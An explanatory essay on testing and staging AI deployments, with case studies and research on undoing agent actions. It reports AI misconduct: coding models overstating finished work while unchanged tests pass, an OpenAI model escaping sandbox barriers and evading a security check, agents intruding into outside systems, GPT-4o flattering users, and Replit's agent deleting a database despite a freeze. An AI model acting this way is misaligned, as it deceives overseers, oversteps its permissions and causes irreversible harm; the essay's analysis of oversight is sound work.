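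Greenblatt describes his day-to-day use of AI systems, mainly Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, in Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026). He found that on large or hard-to-check tasks, they often exaggerated what they had done, played down problems and stopped early. His impression is that AI systems are improving faster at making such work look good than at doing it.

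In one case, Greenblatt asked Opus 4.5 to convert a program to asynchronous code, which can do other work while it waits for something. It wrote new versions of most of the functions but left the program running on the old ones. All the existing tests passed because the code they tested hadn't changed. Its summary barely indicated this, but when Greenblatt asked directly whether it had made the conversion, it answered that it hadn't.

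Another time, AI agents built him a set of test questions that gave away part of the answer. The AI system showed him samples when he asked for them, without comment, and identified the flaw at once when he asked whether it noticed any issues. This is a mild version of Wentworth's fusion generator example, in which the information was available to anyone who thought to ask for it.

Having a second AI system review the work helped, but less than one might hope. When the first system cheated, its work looked better but achieved less, so the reviewers' ratings were sometimes a poor guide to progress. Some reviewers accepted misleading write-ups even when Greenblatt had told them which kind of cheating to look for.

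This is one researcher's experience, mostly with two models, on tasks he chose because they were near the limit of what the models could do. He expects fewer of these problems in ordinary programming with a person closely involved. He doesn't think the systems were deliberately sabotaging his work, and he often couldn't tell misalignment from inability. He sees a 70% chance that this behaviour will be greatly reduced within a year on tasks like his, and about a 45% chance that it will have almost disappeared. But he thinks something similar will very likely persist where experts disagree and checking an answer is nearly as hard as producing it.

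If he is right, records from fast work will improve over the next year because customers complain about the faults they can see, and companies have a strong incentive to fix those first. That doesn't apply to slow work. An organisation that allowed systems into slow work once their error rate in fast work fell to, say, 1% would find more and more systems qualifying, without having learned much about how they would do there.

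### Getting an answer sooner

Fast work is an uncertain guide to slow work, so it would be better to shorten the wait for results in the slow domain itself, which people can do in several ways.

A bank can test an AI system by giving it mortgage applications from ten years ago and comparing its choices with what the borrowers went on to do, which takes an afternoon instead of ten years. This is a good way to reject bad systems but a less good way to approve them, because the bank knows what happened only to the loans it made. Suppose it approved 6,000 of 10,000 applicants, and the AI system would also have approved 1,000 of the 4,000 it refused. The bank has no repayment record for those 1,000, so it can't check whether the system's choices were better than its own. The system may also have been trained on documents written since then, in which case its results partly reflect hindsight. And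 as Carlsmith notes, the world changes after the test, sometimes because of what the AI system does. Ten-year-old loans can't show how house prices would respond if every bank started using the same system.

People can also look for a surrogate measure that has proved reliable. What they need to know about it fits in one line.

effect on the outcome = (effect on the surrogate × the surrogate's effect on the outcome) + effect by other routes

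In CAST, the drugs strongly suppressed extra heartbeats, the surrogate, but were harmful overall. Either suppressing the extra beats did no good, or the drugs did more damage by some other route. Validating a surrogate means showing that earlier treatments had little effect by other routes, but a new treatment can still have a large one. *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1992) describes how the investigators tested a third drug, moricizine, against a placebo after encainide and flecainide had failed, because the first two results hadn't settled whether moricizine would help. A new version of an AI model raises the same problem as a new drug, and companies release new versions far more often than new drugs. Training a system on the surrogate makes the problem worse, because training then favours any route to a good score. A blood test for early kidney damage is safer than most surrogates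 because it measures the harm itself, but only in the kidneys.

In a random audit, people thoroughly examine a few randomly chosen cases without relying on the AI system's account. An insurer might phone 300 randomly chosen people whose claims the system refused. If 1% of refusals were wrong and the callers could recognise them, the callers would have a 95% chance of finding at least one. Audits can considerably shorten the wait for feedback when harm has already happened but nobody has looked for it. They can't reveal harm that is still to come, since someone who audits a new prescription can't see what the drug will do in ten years.

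Audits are also unlikely to catch rare events. To find a fault that affects one case in 100,000, the insurer would have to make about 300,000 calls. If it audits 2% of cases, it has about a 95% chance of catching a system that does something harmful 150 times, but only a 2% chance of catching one that does it once. That is good enough for most insurance errors, but it doesn't protect against a single act that does irreversible damage.

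The lottery should take place after the system has acted, so that nothing about a case reveals that someone will check it. Carlsmith cites an experiment with simulated organisms that shows why. The computer scientist Charles Ofria wanted to limit how fast the organisms multiplied, so he tested each mutant in isolation and deleted it if it multiplied faster than its parent. The organisms evolved to stop multiplying during the test. Ofria then randomised the test's inputs to make it harder to recognise, and the organisms evolved to perform the tasks that sped up their multiplication only some of the time, so some of them passed. They had no understanding of what a test was, and evolved this way purely because he deleted the ones that failed.

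Finally, people can judge how a decision was made without waiting to see how it turns out. In *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* (2022), Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun of the research organisation Ought proposed building AI systems from steps that people can understand, and supervising the steps. For a mortgage, a loan officer could check on the day of the decision whether the system had the applicant's correct income, applied the bank's rules and considered what would happen if interest rates rose. Supervising the steps also removes some of the incentive to corrupt indicators, because a system that isn't rewarded for good results gains nothing by faking them.

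A convincing process can still lead to a bad outcome. Each step in the argument for the heart drugs seemed reasonable. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* describes the case as a standard illustration of why doctors should trust statistics on outcomes over reasoning about mechanisms. It also presents a rival reading by Holman, who argues that drug companies' financial interests distorted the evidence too badly for the case to show which kind of evidence is better. On that reading, the mistake was accepting the reasoning from people who stood to profit from it.

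The reasoning that people review usually comes from the AI system itself. Wentworth remarks that today's models, like people, sometimes settle on an answer and then make up an explanation of how they reached it. A loan officer who reads such an explanation is not checking how the decision was made. To check that, the bank has to arrange the work so that later steps can use only what earlier steps produced, and have people compare some of those results with outside records such as payslips. This takes time and probably reduces performance somewhat. It also requires loan officers who still know what a sound decision looks like, and the bank will have fewer of them each year if its staff stop making these decisions themselves.

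## Releasing an AI system in stages

An organisation learns how an AI system treats real people only when the system starts making decisions about them. Releasing the system in stages lets the organisation learn this while the system can affect only a few people.

### The steps of a rollout

Suppose an electricity supplier receives 10,000 billing complaints a month and wants an AI system to settle them. Customers who dislike a decision can appeal to an independent ombudsman, who overturns 5% of the decisions that the supplier's staff make. An appeal and a ruling together take up to three months.

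The supplier starts by having the system draft a decision on every complaint for a month. Staff make their own decisions without seeing the drafts, and someone compares the two afterwards. This puts no customer at risk, and it will expose a system that misreads bills or refuses every refund. But customers don't receive the system's answers, so the supplier can't tell how they would respond. When a draft differs from the staff's decision, the staff may also be wrong.

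Next, the AI system settles a small share of live complaints, say 1%, or 100 a month. The supplier should choose them at random, since staff might otherwise give the system the easy ones. It should also choose an equal number at random for staff to settle, as a comparison group. Without that group, the supplier couldn't tell whether a rise in successful appeals came from the AI system or from a confusing new tariff.

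The supplier needs far fewer complaints to detect a large fault than a small one. If the ombudsman overturned 25% of the system's decisions instead of 5%, about 50 complaints in each group would give the supplier an 80% chance of detecting the difference. For the same chance of detecting a rise from 5% to 8%, it would need about 1,060 in each group, which would take more than ten months at 1% exposure and about one month at 10%. The supplier therefore has to accept more exposure to detect subtler faults quickly.

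Before the system goes live, the supplier writes down the gate, which is the condition for expanding its use. The gate might let the system go from handling 10% of complaints to 30% only if the ombudsman's rulings show, with reasonable confidence, that it does no more than three percentage points worse than the staff. It should also fix the date of the check, because a manager who checks every week and expands at the first good result will probably get one eventually, even if the system is bad. If a bad system has a 10% chance of passing each check, and the checks are independent, it has a 65% chance of passing at least one of ten checks.

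During the hold period, the supplier keeps exposure constant while it waits for the outcomes. If the system passes, the supplier expands to the next step and holds again. For complaints from businesses, the supplier should start again from the first step, with the system running alongside staff, however well it has handled complaints from households.

The supplier also sets a stop condition in advance, and stopping the system should require much less evidence than passing the gate. For example, the supplier might return all complaints to staff if the system ever cuts off a household that depends on medical equipment, and let the supervisor on duty order this without asking anyone. Knight Capital had no such procedure for stopping its system.

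### How long to hold

A stage must last at least as long as the feedback latency, because the organisation can't judge the stage before its outcomes appear. Usually it must last longer, since the cases take time to arrive. If the supplier needs n outcomes, receives V complaints a month, gives the system a share s of them and waits L months for each outcome, the stage lasts about

n/(sV) + L

For 1,060 complaints at 10% exposure, that is one month to collect the cases and three more to learn how they turned out.

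An organisation that expands by the calendar can break this rule without noticing. If exposure doubles every d months, it grows during the wait for an outcome by a factor of

2^(L/d)

If exposure doubles every six months and outcomes take three years to appear, L/d is 6, and exposure grows 64-fold before the first outcomes are known. After enough doublings, most cases are recent, and only about one in 64 of all the cases the system has handled is old enough to have an outcome.

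| Time until an outcome appears | Growth in exposure by then, if it doubles every six months | Share of all cases old enough to judge |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.12-fold | 89% |
| 6 months | 2-fold | 50% |
| 1 year | 4-fold | 25% |
| 3 years | 64-fold | 1.6% |

A cautious organisation might start at 1% and double exposure only after each hold, which takes seven holds to reach every case. If errors show within a day, as with the wrongly blocked payments, it could finish in about a week. If they take three years to show, it would need 21 years. Tenfold steps would reduce that to two holds and six years, but the last step would expose ten times as many people as the stage before to any fault the earlier stages missed. A good early measure, where one exists, is therefore especially valuable when feedback is slow.

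### CrowdStrike's 78 minutes

CrowdStrike sells security software that runs deep inside Windows computers and receives frequent updates about methods of attack. According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), the company released an update on 19 July 2024 to gather data on possible new techniques. Computers that installed it crashed, restarted and crashed again. CrowdStrike withdrew the update 78 minutes after releasing it. TechTarget's *CrowdStrike* reports that Microsoft counted about 8.5 million affected devices. These were under 1% of all Windows devices, but they included computers at hospitals and airlines.

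The CrowdStrike update needed 21 inputs, but the software supplied only 20. Earlier updates of the same type had worked since March because none needed the 21st. The company released new versions of its main program in stages but sent these smaller updates to everyone at once.

Staging would have worked well here because the fault showed almost immediately. If CrowdStrike had started with 1% of the machines and held for an hour, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. A computer stuck in a restart loop can't send an error report, so CrowdStrike would have had to count the machines that came back online before expanding the release. Holding an update also leaves customers unprotected against new attacks for a while, but this one was meant to gather data and could probably have waited an hour.

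Withdrawing CrowdStrike's update protected computers that had not yet installed it. On many of the others, someone had to start the computer in a special mode and delete the faulty file. CrowdStrike reported in its *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) that on 29 July, ten days after the outage, the number of Windows machines running its software was about 99% of the previous level. By then the company had tightened its tests and added more deployment stages with checks between them, according to its *Executive Summary Root Cause Analysis Channel File 291* (2024).

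### Driverless cars and the return to the freeway

Driverless taxis are a harder case because some of their faults appear only in rare situations. Alphabet's Waymo, the largest American operator, serves 15 US cities. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) describes an expansion process that starts with closed-course trials and continues in phases on public roads. *Self-Driving Cars on U.S. Freeways* reports that Waymo drove employees, journalists and other guests on freeways for more than a year before it took paying customers there.

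Waymo's cars had driven 127 million miles without a human driver by September 2025, according to CleanTechnica's *Waymo Safety Hub Update Features Data From 127 Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2025). Waymo puts the total at 271.3 million by June 2026, a rate that doubles the total roughly every eight months. Since people usually notice a crash at once, this pace leaves plenty of time to learn about common crashes.

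Waymo calculates that its cars had 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries than average human drivers would have had over the same distance (about 3 instead of 58), and 82% fewer crashes causing any injury. The company made these comparisons itself, but based them on crash reports that federal regulators require and publish. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reports that accidents involving Waymo cars in Los Angeles tripled in a year as the fleet grew, even though crashes per mile fell.

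Deaths are much rarer than injuries, so evidence about them accumulates slowly. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), the research organisation RAND calculated that a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that it kills people no more often than American drivers did. Waymo has only recently driven about that far, and a fleet with even one fatal crash would need more miles. Analysts also caution that the cars travel only on urban roads mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026).

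Waymo's human benchmark leaves out freeways, where its cars have repeatedly driven into construction zones. The company opened freeway rides in California to customers in November 2025. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo filed with NHTSA, the federal road safety regulator, describes 13 such entries. Six happened in Phoenix on 11 and 19 April 2026, when cars drove past signs closing the ramps. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had made some changes. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes, and Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day. It recalled 3,871 vehicles, began installing new software on 16 June and started returning to freeways on 25 June.

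Waymo therefore stopped quickly, but it had little evidence that the repair worked. It had listed entries into construction zones on three dates in about six months of freeway service, or one date every two months. Even if the new software had changed nothing, there would have been about a 37% chance of going two months without another entry. To be 95% confident that entries had become less frequent, Waymo would have needed about six months without one at the same level of freeway driving. More driving would shorten the wait, and tests in staged construction zones on a closed course could shorten it further. But according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*, the company was already expanding its California service area in August.

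On 5 November, a little over four months after the return, three Waymo cars entered an active construction zone near Burlingame. The next day a Waymo car tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were slowing traffic in San Francisco. The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* reports that California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) banned the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, and will keep the ban until Waymo shows that its corrections are effective. Waymo had already taken corrective action for similar incidents in May, the DMV noted, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Waymo then restricted freeway driving in its other markets. Its cars still serve customers on ordinary streets, and it plans to continue freeway tests with specialists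 behind the wheel, in effect going back a stage.

Waymo filed another recall over closed freeway lanes on 19 November and was still working on the remedy the next day, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. Nobody reported a collision or injury in those freeway incidents.

Two other repairs had similar problems. In December 2025 Waymo recalled about 3,000 cars because some had driven past stopped school buses. Federal investigators are now investigating whether the software update failed, since most of the violations came after Waymo said it had installed it. On 20 April 2026 an empty car drove into a flooded road, and Waymo introduced restrictions the same day, as Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* reports. In May it paused service in Georgia and Texas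 because its cars were entering flooded streets. A repair should pass its own gate before exposure returns to its former level, and the test should include enough of the situations that caused the failure, because millions of miles on dry, open roads reveal very little about how a car handles floods or traffic cones.

The suspension of Cruise, Waymo's former rival, shows what happens when whoever decides if a release can move to its next stage depends on the company for information. In August 2023 a California regulator allowed Cruise, owned by General Motors, to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. Days later, a Cruise car collided with a fire truck, and the DMV had the company halve its fleet. On 2 October the driver of another car hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car stopped, then pulled over with her underneath, dragging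 her about 20 feet.

The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October (TechYes, *California dmv suspends cruise robotaxi permit safety*, 2023). The agency accused the company of not disclosing the dragging when they first discussed the crash. Cruise said it had shown the full video, but later admitted giving federal investigators a false report that omitted the dragging. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024. The DMV got feedback soon enough and had the power to stop the cars, but for several days it lacked an account of the crash that it could trust.

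### Utah's prescription renewals

In January 2026, Utah began a staged pilot in which an AI system made by Doctronic renews prescriptions that a doctor or other licensed professional has already issued. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* provides for a three-phase review. The system may renew a drug for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it may not start a new treatment, change an existing one or handle controlled substances.

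Published accounts of Utah's AI prescription-renewal pilot differ on how much review is required before the system may act alone. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* reports that doctors check the first 250 prescriptions in each drug class before the system may act alone in that class. Fortune (2026) describes the same rule, followed by checks on 10% of later cases. But Healthesystems, a firm that manages prescription benefits, and Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* both describe a review of the first 250 patients' renewals before they go through, and of the next 1,000 patients' renewals afterwards. The difference matters because the pilot covers 190 drugs, so 250 patients would average little more than one renewal per drug if each renewed a single prescription.

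Even 250 flawless renewals in one class would show only that the error rate is probably below 1.2%, by the rule of three. In the first results, the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases and passed the rest to a doctor, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. Reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, for the other 9%. If those rates held for 10,000 requests without prior review, the system would issue about 650 renewals that a doctor would have wanted to look into first. Most of them might be harmless, since wanting more information doesn't mean the renewal was wrong. The system also erred in the safer direction, as doctors thought 31% of the cases it passed to them didn't need their review.

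A doctor's agreement with the AI system is a surrogate for patient outcomes, and in this pilot it partly depends on the system, because the doctors judged each renewal from information that the system had gathered. If the system failed to ask about a new symptom, the doctor might also approve the renewal without knowing about it. The reviewers also worked for Doctronic, although Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the state has begun an independent review. A better gate would measure patient outcomes as well as agreement. For a drug that can damage the kidneys, the hold would have to last until patients had taken the renewed supply and had a blood test.

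In April, Utah's Medical Licensing Board, which learned of the agreement only after the state had made it, asked for a suspension. It argued that a renewal requires a new clinical assessment. The state replied that the pilot was still in phase one, with doctors checking every recommendation. This answers the board's concern about the first patients but leaves open what evidence would justify removing the doctors later. Michelle Mello, a health law professor at Stanford, warned that companies might change a tool significantly after the state had accepted it, with less scrutiny than at the start.

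By October, the wider experiment had grown to include pilots by Doctronic, Legion, Nolla and August AI, and the health systems Intermountain and University of Utah Health had signed on, according to *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026). Each added company exposes more patients across the state, even if every company keeps to its own stages, so someone needs to track the total.

### GPT-2 and the case for iterative deployment

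Developers of general AI models face an extra difficulty because they can't list in advance everything people will do with the models. OpenAI made an early attempt at staged release with its text generator GPT-2. It feared that people would use the model to mass-produce fake news and spam, so in February 2019 it published only the smallest of four versions, with 124 million parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model). It released larger versions in May and August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion parameters, in November. Between releases, it worked with outside researchers to study misuse and ways to detect machine-written text.

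OpenAI reported in November that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. That could mean the danger was small, or that nine months was too short to detect misuse. Facebook, for instance, disclosed Russia's use of fake accounts around the 2016 American election about ten months after the vote. OpenAI also didn't fully control the timetable. In August 2019 two graduate students from Brown University published their own reproduction of the full-size model, trained with about $50,000 worth of computing.

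OpenAI later made a general case for this practice, which it calls iterative deployment. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, did so in *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), where AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do intellectual work about as well as people. He argued that releasing a series of increasingly capable systems gives people and institutions time to adapt, and gives the company chances to learn from mistakes while the stakes are lower. He added that OpenAI would significantly change its plans if the balance of benefits and dangers shifted.

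Each step in this argument is a new model, which may reach millions of people at once. Suppose a company releases a new model every six months, and a model's effect on pupils' learning takes three years to appear. Six more models will have come out by the time anyone can judge the first. Society may have got used to AI in that time, which is part of what Altman wanted, but the company will have decided to release those six models without knowing how the first affected learning.

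OpenAI restated its case in 2025 in *How we think about safety and alignment*, describing its caution over GPT-2 as suited to a world in which AGI arrives in a sudden leap and saying it now expected continuous progress. Fortune (2025) reports that Miles Brundage, the company's former head of policy research, accused it of rewriting history. He had worked on the GPT-2 release and regarded it as an example of iterative deployment. More importantly, he objected that the post seemed to favour releasing a model unless somebody had overwhelming evidence of immediate danger. A gate instead puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to expand the release.

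Staged release also depends on what the developer measures before expanding access. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, and withdrew the update within days because it flattered users excessively. In a trial with a comparison group, the small share of users given the update had seemed to like it, but some expert testers felt that something was slightly off. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reactions, which flattery could improve, than to the testers' warning.

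### Restricted launches and an internal pause

A company can also stage a release by limiting who gets the model. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding weaknesses in software, to selected organisations for defensive work and withheld it from the public. This gives defenders time to repair their software before attackers have similar tools, which is useful even if the company learns nothing from the restricted stage. But an organisation selected for its trustworthiness will probably behave well, so the company can learn little from its conduct about what the public would do with the same model.

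OpenAI also released GPT-6 Astra in stages. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* disclosed preliminary evidence that Astra might reach "Critical", the highest level on the company's scale of cyber capability. On 3 September, OpenAI began giving the model to a limited set of organisations and said it planned to extend access to paying ChatGPT users over the following days (*GPT-6 Astra*, September 2026). The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, and Axios reported that month that only a small group of testers would have access to the model's full cyber capabilities.

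A few days may be long enough to learn whether people can easily talk the model out of its refusals, but they are too short to learn whether anyone has used it to break into a network. OpenAI took up to 54 days to find its own agent's intrusion into Australia's Medicare portal, even though it had the agent's records. The restriction on Astra's most dangerous capabilities therefore matters more than the short time between the first customers getting access and the rest getting it.

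*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 20 July 2026) gives the fullest account of a developer going back a stage. OpenAI had given a few employees monitored access to an unreleased model that could work on its own for very long periods. In one test, OpenAI told the model to post its results only to an internal channel, but the model instead followed the instructions in the public benchmark it was working on, which said to submit results to a public website. It spent an hour finding a weakness in the barriers around it, then submitted its work. In another case, it got round a security check while trying to obtain other systems' private solutions.

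OpenAI's existing tests had not revealed this behaviour. The company paused access, built new tests from the failures, and trained the model to remember its instructions better during long tasks. It also added a monitor that examines all the steps of a task together and can pause the task, because a series of acceptable steps can lead to an unacceptable result. OpenAI then repeated a small set of the tasks that had gone wrong. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. The company restored limited access, and several weeks later it had observed no serious evasion of the safeguards.

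This is close to what the staging rule recommends, and it is good evidence that limited use can reveal faults that tests miss. The evidence that the repair worked is weaker, because OpenAI did not publish how many tasks it repeated or what share of unwanted actions the safeguards caught, and it tested the safeguards on the kind of failure they were built to stop. One of the supposedly minor misses was a command to shut down every process the model had permission to stop on its machine, which failed only because it timed out. OpenAI had also not yet discovered the Medicare intrusion of 18 June when it published the account. The intrusion may have involved a different model, but it shows that weeks without an observed incident can prove little.

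Even the early stage had effects that OpenAI couldn't undo. The company quickly closed the public submission, but other contestants had already seen the method and used it in later record attempts, including one by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. The method was a better way to train a small language model and hurt nobody, but OpenAI would have been just as unable to withdraw a dangerous discovery.

### Where small stages fall short

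Developers can catch common failures by releasing a system in small stages, but they will usually miss rare ones. A stage with 10,000 cases has only about a 1% chance of revealing a catastrophic mistake that the system makes once in a million cases. Extending a stage helps only if the system keeps encountering new cases. Developers can look for rare failures more directly by creating the conditions that might cause them, such as a simulated flood or a deliberate attempt to mislead the system, but they have to think of those conditions first.

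Some failures also depend on scale. Waymo's cars stalled during a power outage in San Francisco. Hundreds of cars stalling at once can block ambulances across a city, and a trial with ten cars would not have shown how bad that could get. A company can partly test for this by switching off the shared service that its systems depend on, preferably while people can still move the cars.

Once a developer releases a model's weights (its trained parameters), it can't take them back. Anyone who downloads them can run the model, copy it or remove its safeguards. When OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages, it could delay the next version but couldn't recall the ones it had already released. A developer that wants to publish weights can first offer the model through its own servers, where it can limit use and shut off access. It will catch some problems at that stage, but it can't fully learn what people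 will do once they can alter the model themselves.

An AI system can also affect the outside world while it is still being tested. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Developers therefore have to limit what capable agents can reach during training and testing, as well as after release. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*, OpenAI restarted its work in steps after the incident. It assessed individual workloads before letting them resume, prioritized moving safety research into more secure environments, and kept many of Astra's workloads paused until it had moved them too.

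## Undoing AI actions and returning work to people

After people stop an AI system, they still have to repair what it did and do its work without it. An organisation may be able to do only one of these. A bank with a complete log could reverse every wrong entry but have nobody left who knows how to approve a loan. A clinic's receptionists could easily go back to booking by hand but have no way to recall 500 letters that its AI system sent to the wrong patients.

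### Repairing one mistake

Suppose a letting agency has an AI agent that deals with tenants who move out. When one man leaves, the agent confuses him with another tenant, a woman with the same surname. It marks her flat as empty in the agency's database, e-mails her his new address, and pays her his $1,200 deposit.

The database edit is the easiest to reverse. The agency can take snapshots, which are copies of all the data at one moment, and roll the database back to one. But if it takes a snapshot every midnight and finds the mistake at three in the afternoon, a full rollback also erases the rent payments that staff recorded that morning. A log that keeps the old and new value of every change is better because the agency can use it to correct only the wrong entry. Neither method reverses what people did because of the entry, so the tenant stays locked out if a locksmith has already changed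 the lock on the "empty" flat.

The payment is harder to undo. The agency can ask the woman to return the money and meanwhile pay the right tenant out of its own funds. This compensating action makes him whole, but the agency loses up to $1,200 if she has spent the money. The e-mail is even harder to undo. A correction and an apology may help, but someone the other tenant never chose to tell now knows where he lives.

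All of this is easier if the software doesn't act immediately. With delayed execution, e-mails and payments wait in a queue, and anyone who spots a mistake in time can cancel them.

| Action | While it is waiting | After it has taken effect |
|---|---|---|
| Database edit | Discard it | Restore the entry, but not what people did because of it |
| Payment | Cancel it | Ask for the money back and pay the right tenant |
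| E-mail | Cancel it | Send a correction, which doesn't undo the disclosure |

A delay helps only with mistakes that someone finds before it ends. If people find half of all mistakes within an hour and 90% within a week, holding every action for an hour stops half of them. A week's hold stops 90% but makes every tenant wait a week for a deposit.

In 1987 Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed splitting long database jobs into steps and pairing each step with a compensating step that offsets it, an arrangement they called a saga. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) applies this idea to AI agents. Its software logs an agent's actions and, after a failure, compensates for later actions before the earlier ones they depended on. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) notes that this works only if an opposite action exists and the system fills in its details correctly,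 and that some systems get those details from a language model. The repair can then contain the same kind of mistake as the original action.

*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) would require explicit permission in advance for actions that nobody can compensate for. If Anthropic's estimate that 0.8% of agents' actions appear irreversible is roughly right, this need not slow an agent down much. The agency can also limit what the agent can do. If the agent can pay out no more than $2,000 a day, and the agency always finds a faulty payment within five days, it can't lose more than $10,000 before someone steps in.

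### Undo tools for agents

In *GoEX*, an early design for agents, Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) proposed that people check an agent's results afterwards instead of approving each action beforehand, because judging a result is often easier than judging the code that will produce it. They conceded that for an audit report it may be better to check the process. Checking afterwards is safe only if people can undo what they reject or if the possible damage is small.

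GoEX offers two ways to undo a change to a database. In the first, the database keeps the change provisional until the user accepts it. This is reliable, but other users may have to wait. In the second, a language model writes an opposite command for each action. Everyone can keep working, but the opposite command may be wrong, so GoEX tests it on a small mock database and records which reversals worked for later use. For actions on outside services, Patil and his co-authors say their approach allows the model to be "wrong at most once". That is reasonable for a misfiled message, but not for an action that deletes the only copy of something. Where no undo exists, GoEX restricts access, for example by letting an agent read e-mail but not send it. The paper presents a design and doesn't measure how often the undo succeeds.

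Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *STRATUS*, report measurements of a system of the same name that repairs faults in cloud computing services. The system records the state of a service before each attempted repair, then runs up to 20 commands. Afterwards it computes a severity score from the number of alerts, broken service commitments and unhealthy machines. If the score has risen or the service has crashed, a separate undo agent reverses the commands, starting with the last. STRATUS blocks commands it can't reverse, or replaces them with ones it can. For instance, it moves a file to a backup disk instead of deleting it.

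With OpenAI's GPT-4o as the underlying model, STRATUS fixed 9 of 13 simulated faults when it undid each failed repair before trying again. When it retried without undoing the failed repair, it fixed only 3 and took longer on average. With a single attempt, it fixed 2. Failed repairs apparently left the service in a state where further attempts rarely helped. Thirteen problems are too few for precise percentages, and the model dates from 2024, but the difference is large. A second set of tests is less convincing. STRATUS solved half of those problems, but in eight cases it did so by restarting the affected component, which cleared the simulated fault but would not clear many real ones.

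The guarantee is that STRATUS never leaves a service worse than it found it. This assumes that the undo works perfectly, which Chen and his co-authors admit is difficult in practice, and that the severity score is reliable. If a repair broke the service and also silenced the alerts, the score could fall and STRATUS would keep the repair. The guarantee also doesn't cover harm done during the attempt. In one of the paper's illustrations, severity rises from 15 to 30 before the undo brings it back to 15, and customers would have had worse service in the meantime.

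*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer system based on delayed execution. The agent works on a private copy of the files while outgoing messages and other outside actions wait in an outbox. When the task is finished, Cordon checks it as a whole. This can catch harm that isn't visible in any single step, such as when an agent reads a log containing a password, summarises it, and posts the summary in a staff chat. Cordon stopped all 45 test tasks that ended in a harmful action, while checks modelled on existing defences stopped 14. But the researchers built both the tasks and the system, and harm in ordinary use will probably fit Cordon's rules less neatly.

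In their rollback test, they restored the files after a failed task and checked whether the work could continue. It could in all 15 trials with Cordon, but in none with the ordinary restore command in Git, the standard tool programmers use to keep old versions of files. That command restores only the files Git is tracking, and the agent had left other things behind. A more thorough Git cleanup succeeded in 12 trials. More generally, people who say they have "restored the old version" may have restored only part of it. Once an action has left the outbox, Cordon can only record it so that people can compensate for it.

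### When the repair does harm

Agents are especially risky when an action fails halfway. If the letting agency's agent sends a payment and the connection drops before the bank confirms it, the agent doesn't know whether the money has gone. If it tries again, it may pay the tenant twice. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) recommends treating the payment as uncertain until the bank's records show whether it went through.

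Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong*, measured how often agents make things worse when they try to recover from a partly completed action. In recorded runs from AppWorld, a simulation of everyday apps, they found 143 cases in which an agent's code failed after making some changes and they could determine what happened next. In 30 of these, the agent's recovery did harm that remained at the end of the run. After weighting for how they drew the sample, they estimate the rate at about a quarter. Two thirds of the harmful recoveries repeated something the agent had already done. The others deleted a user's data or took a new wrong action, such as ordering the wrong product.

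Trofimov and Novikov found that blocking any request that looks the same as an earlier one would have caught every harmful change in only 14 to 18 of the 30 cases. In 30 episodes, it would also have blocked changes that the task required. Two identical $50 payments, for example, can be one payment sent twice by mistake or two payments that the customer owes.

Rolling back the agent itself can cause the same trouble. *Revisable by Design* (2026) distinguishes an agent's memory, which people can always roll back, from the state of the world, which they often can't. If the agency returns its agent to the moment before a payment, the agent has no record of having paid and may pay again. *Always-On Agents* (2026) describes agents repeating actions in this way after restarts. It also found that only 27 of the 435 works it reviewed offered any way to roll back.

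The same survey recommends that every outside action carry a link to the records that justified it. These links are especially useful where feedback is slow. If the agency learns after 400 days that its agent has been calculating deposits by the wrong rule, it can use the links to list every deposit that depended on the rule and correct only those. Restoring a snapshot would erase 400 days of mostly correct work.

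Agents repair many of their own errors. *When to Intervene?* (2026) found that agents recovered from 55% of 1,202 errors in computer tasks and 33% of 201 errors in web tasks before the run ended. These figures don't show whether agents can repair a mistake that surfaces a month later. Companies that use such agents in their own computing operations report encouraging results, but *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026) notes that every report comes from the operator that built the agent.

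### Replit's deleted database

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with Replit's AI agent. The agent deleted his production database, which held the application's live data, despite a freeze he had declared on all changes.

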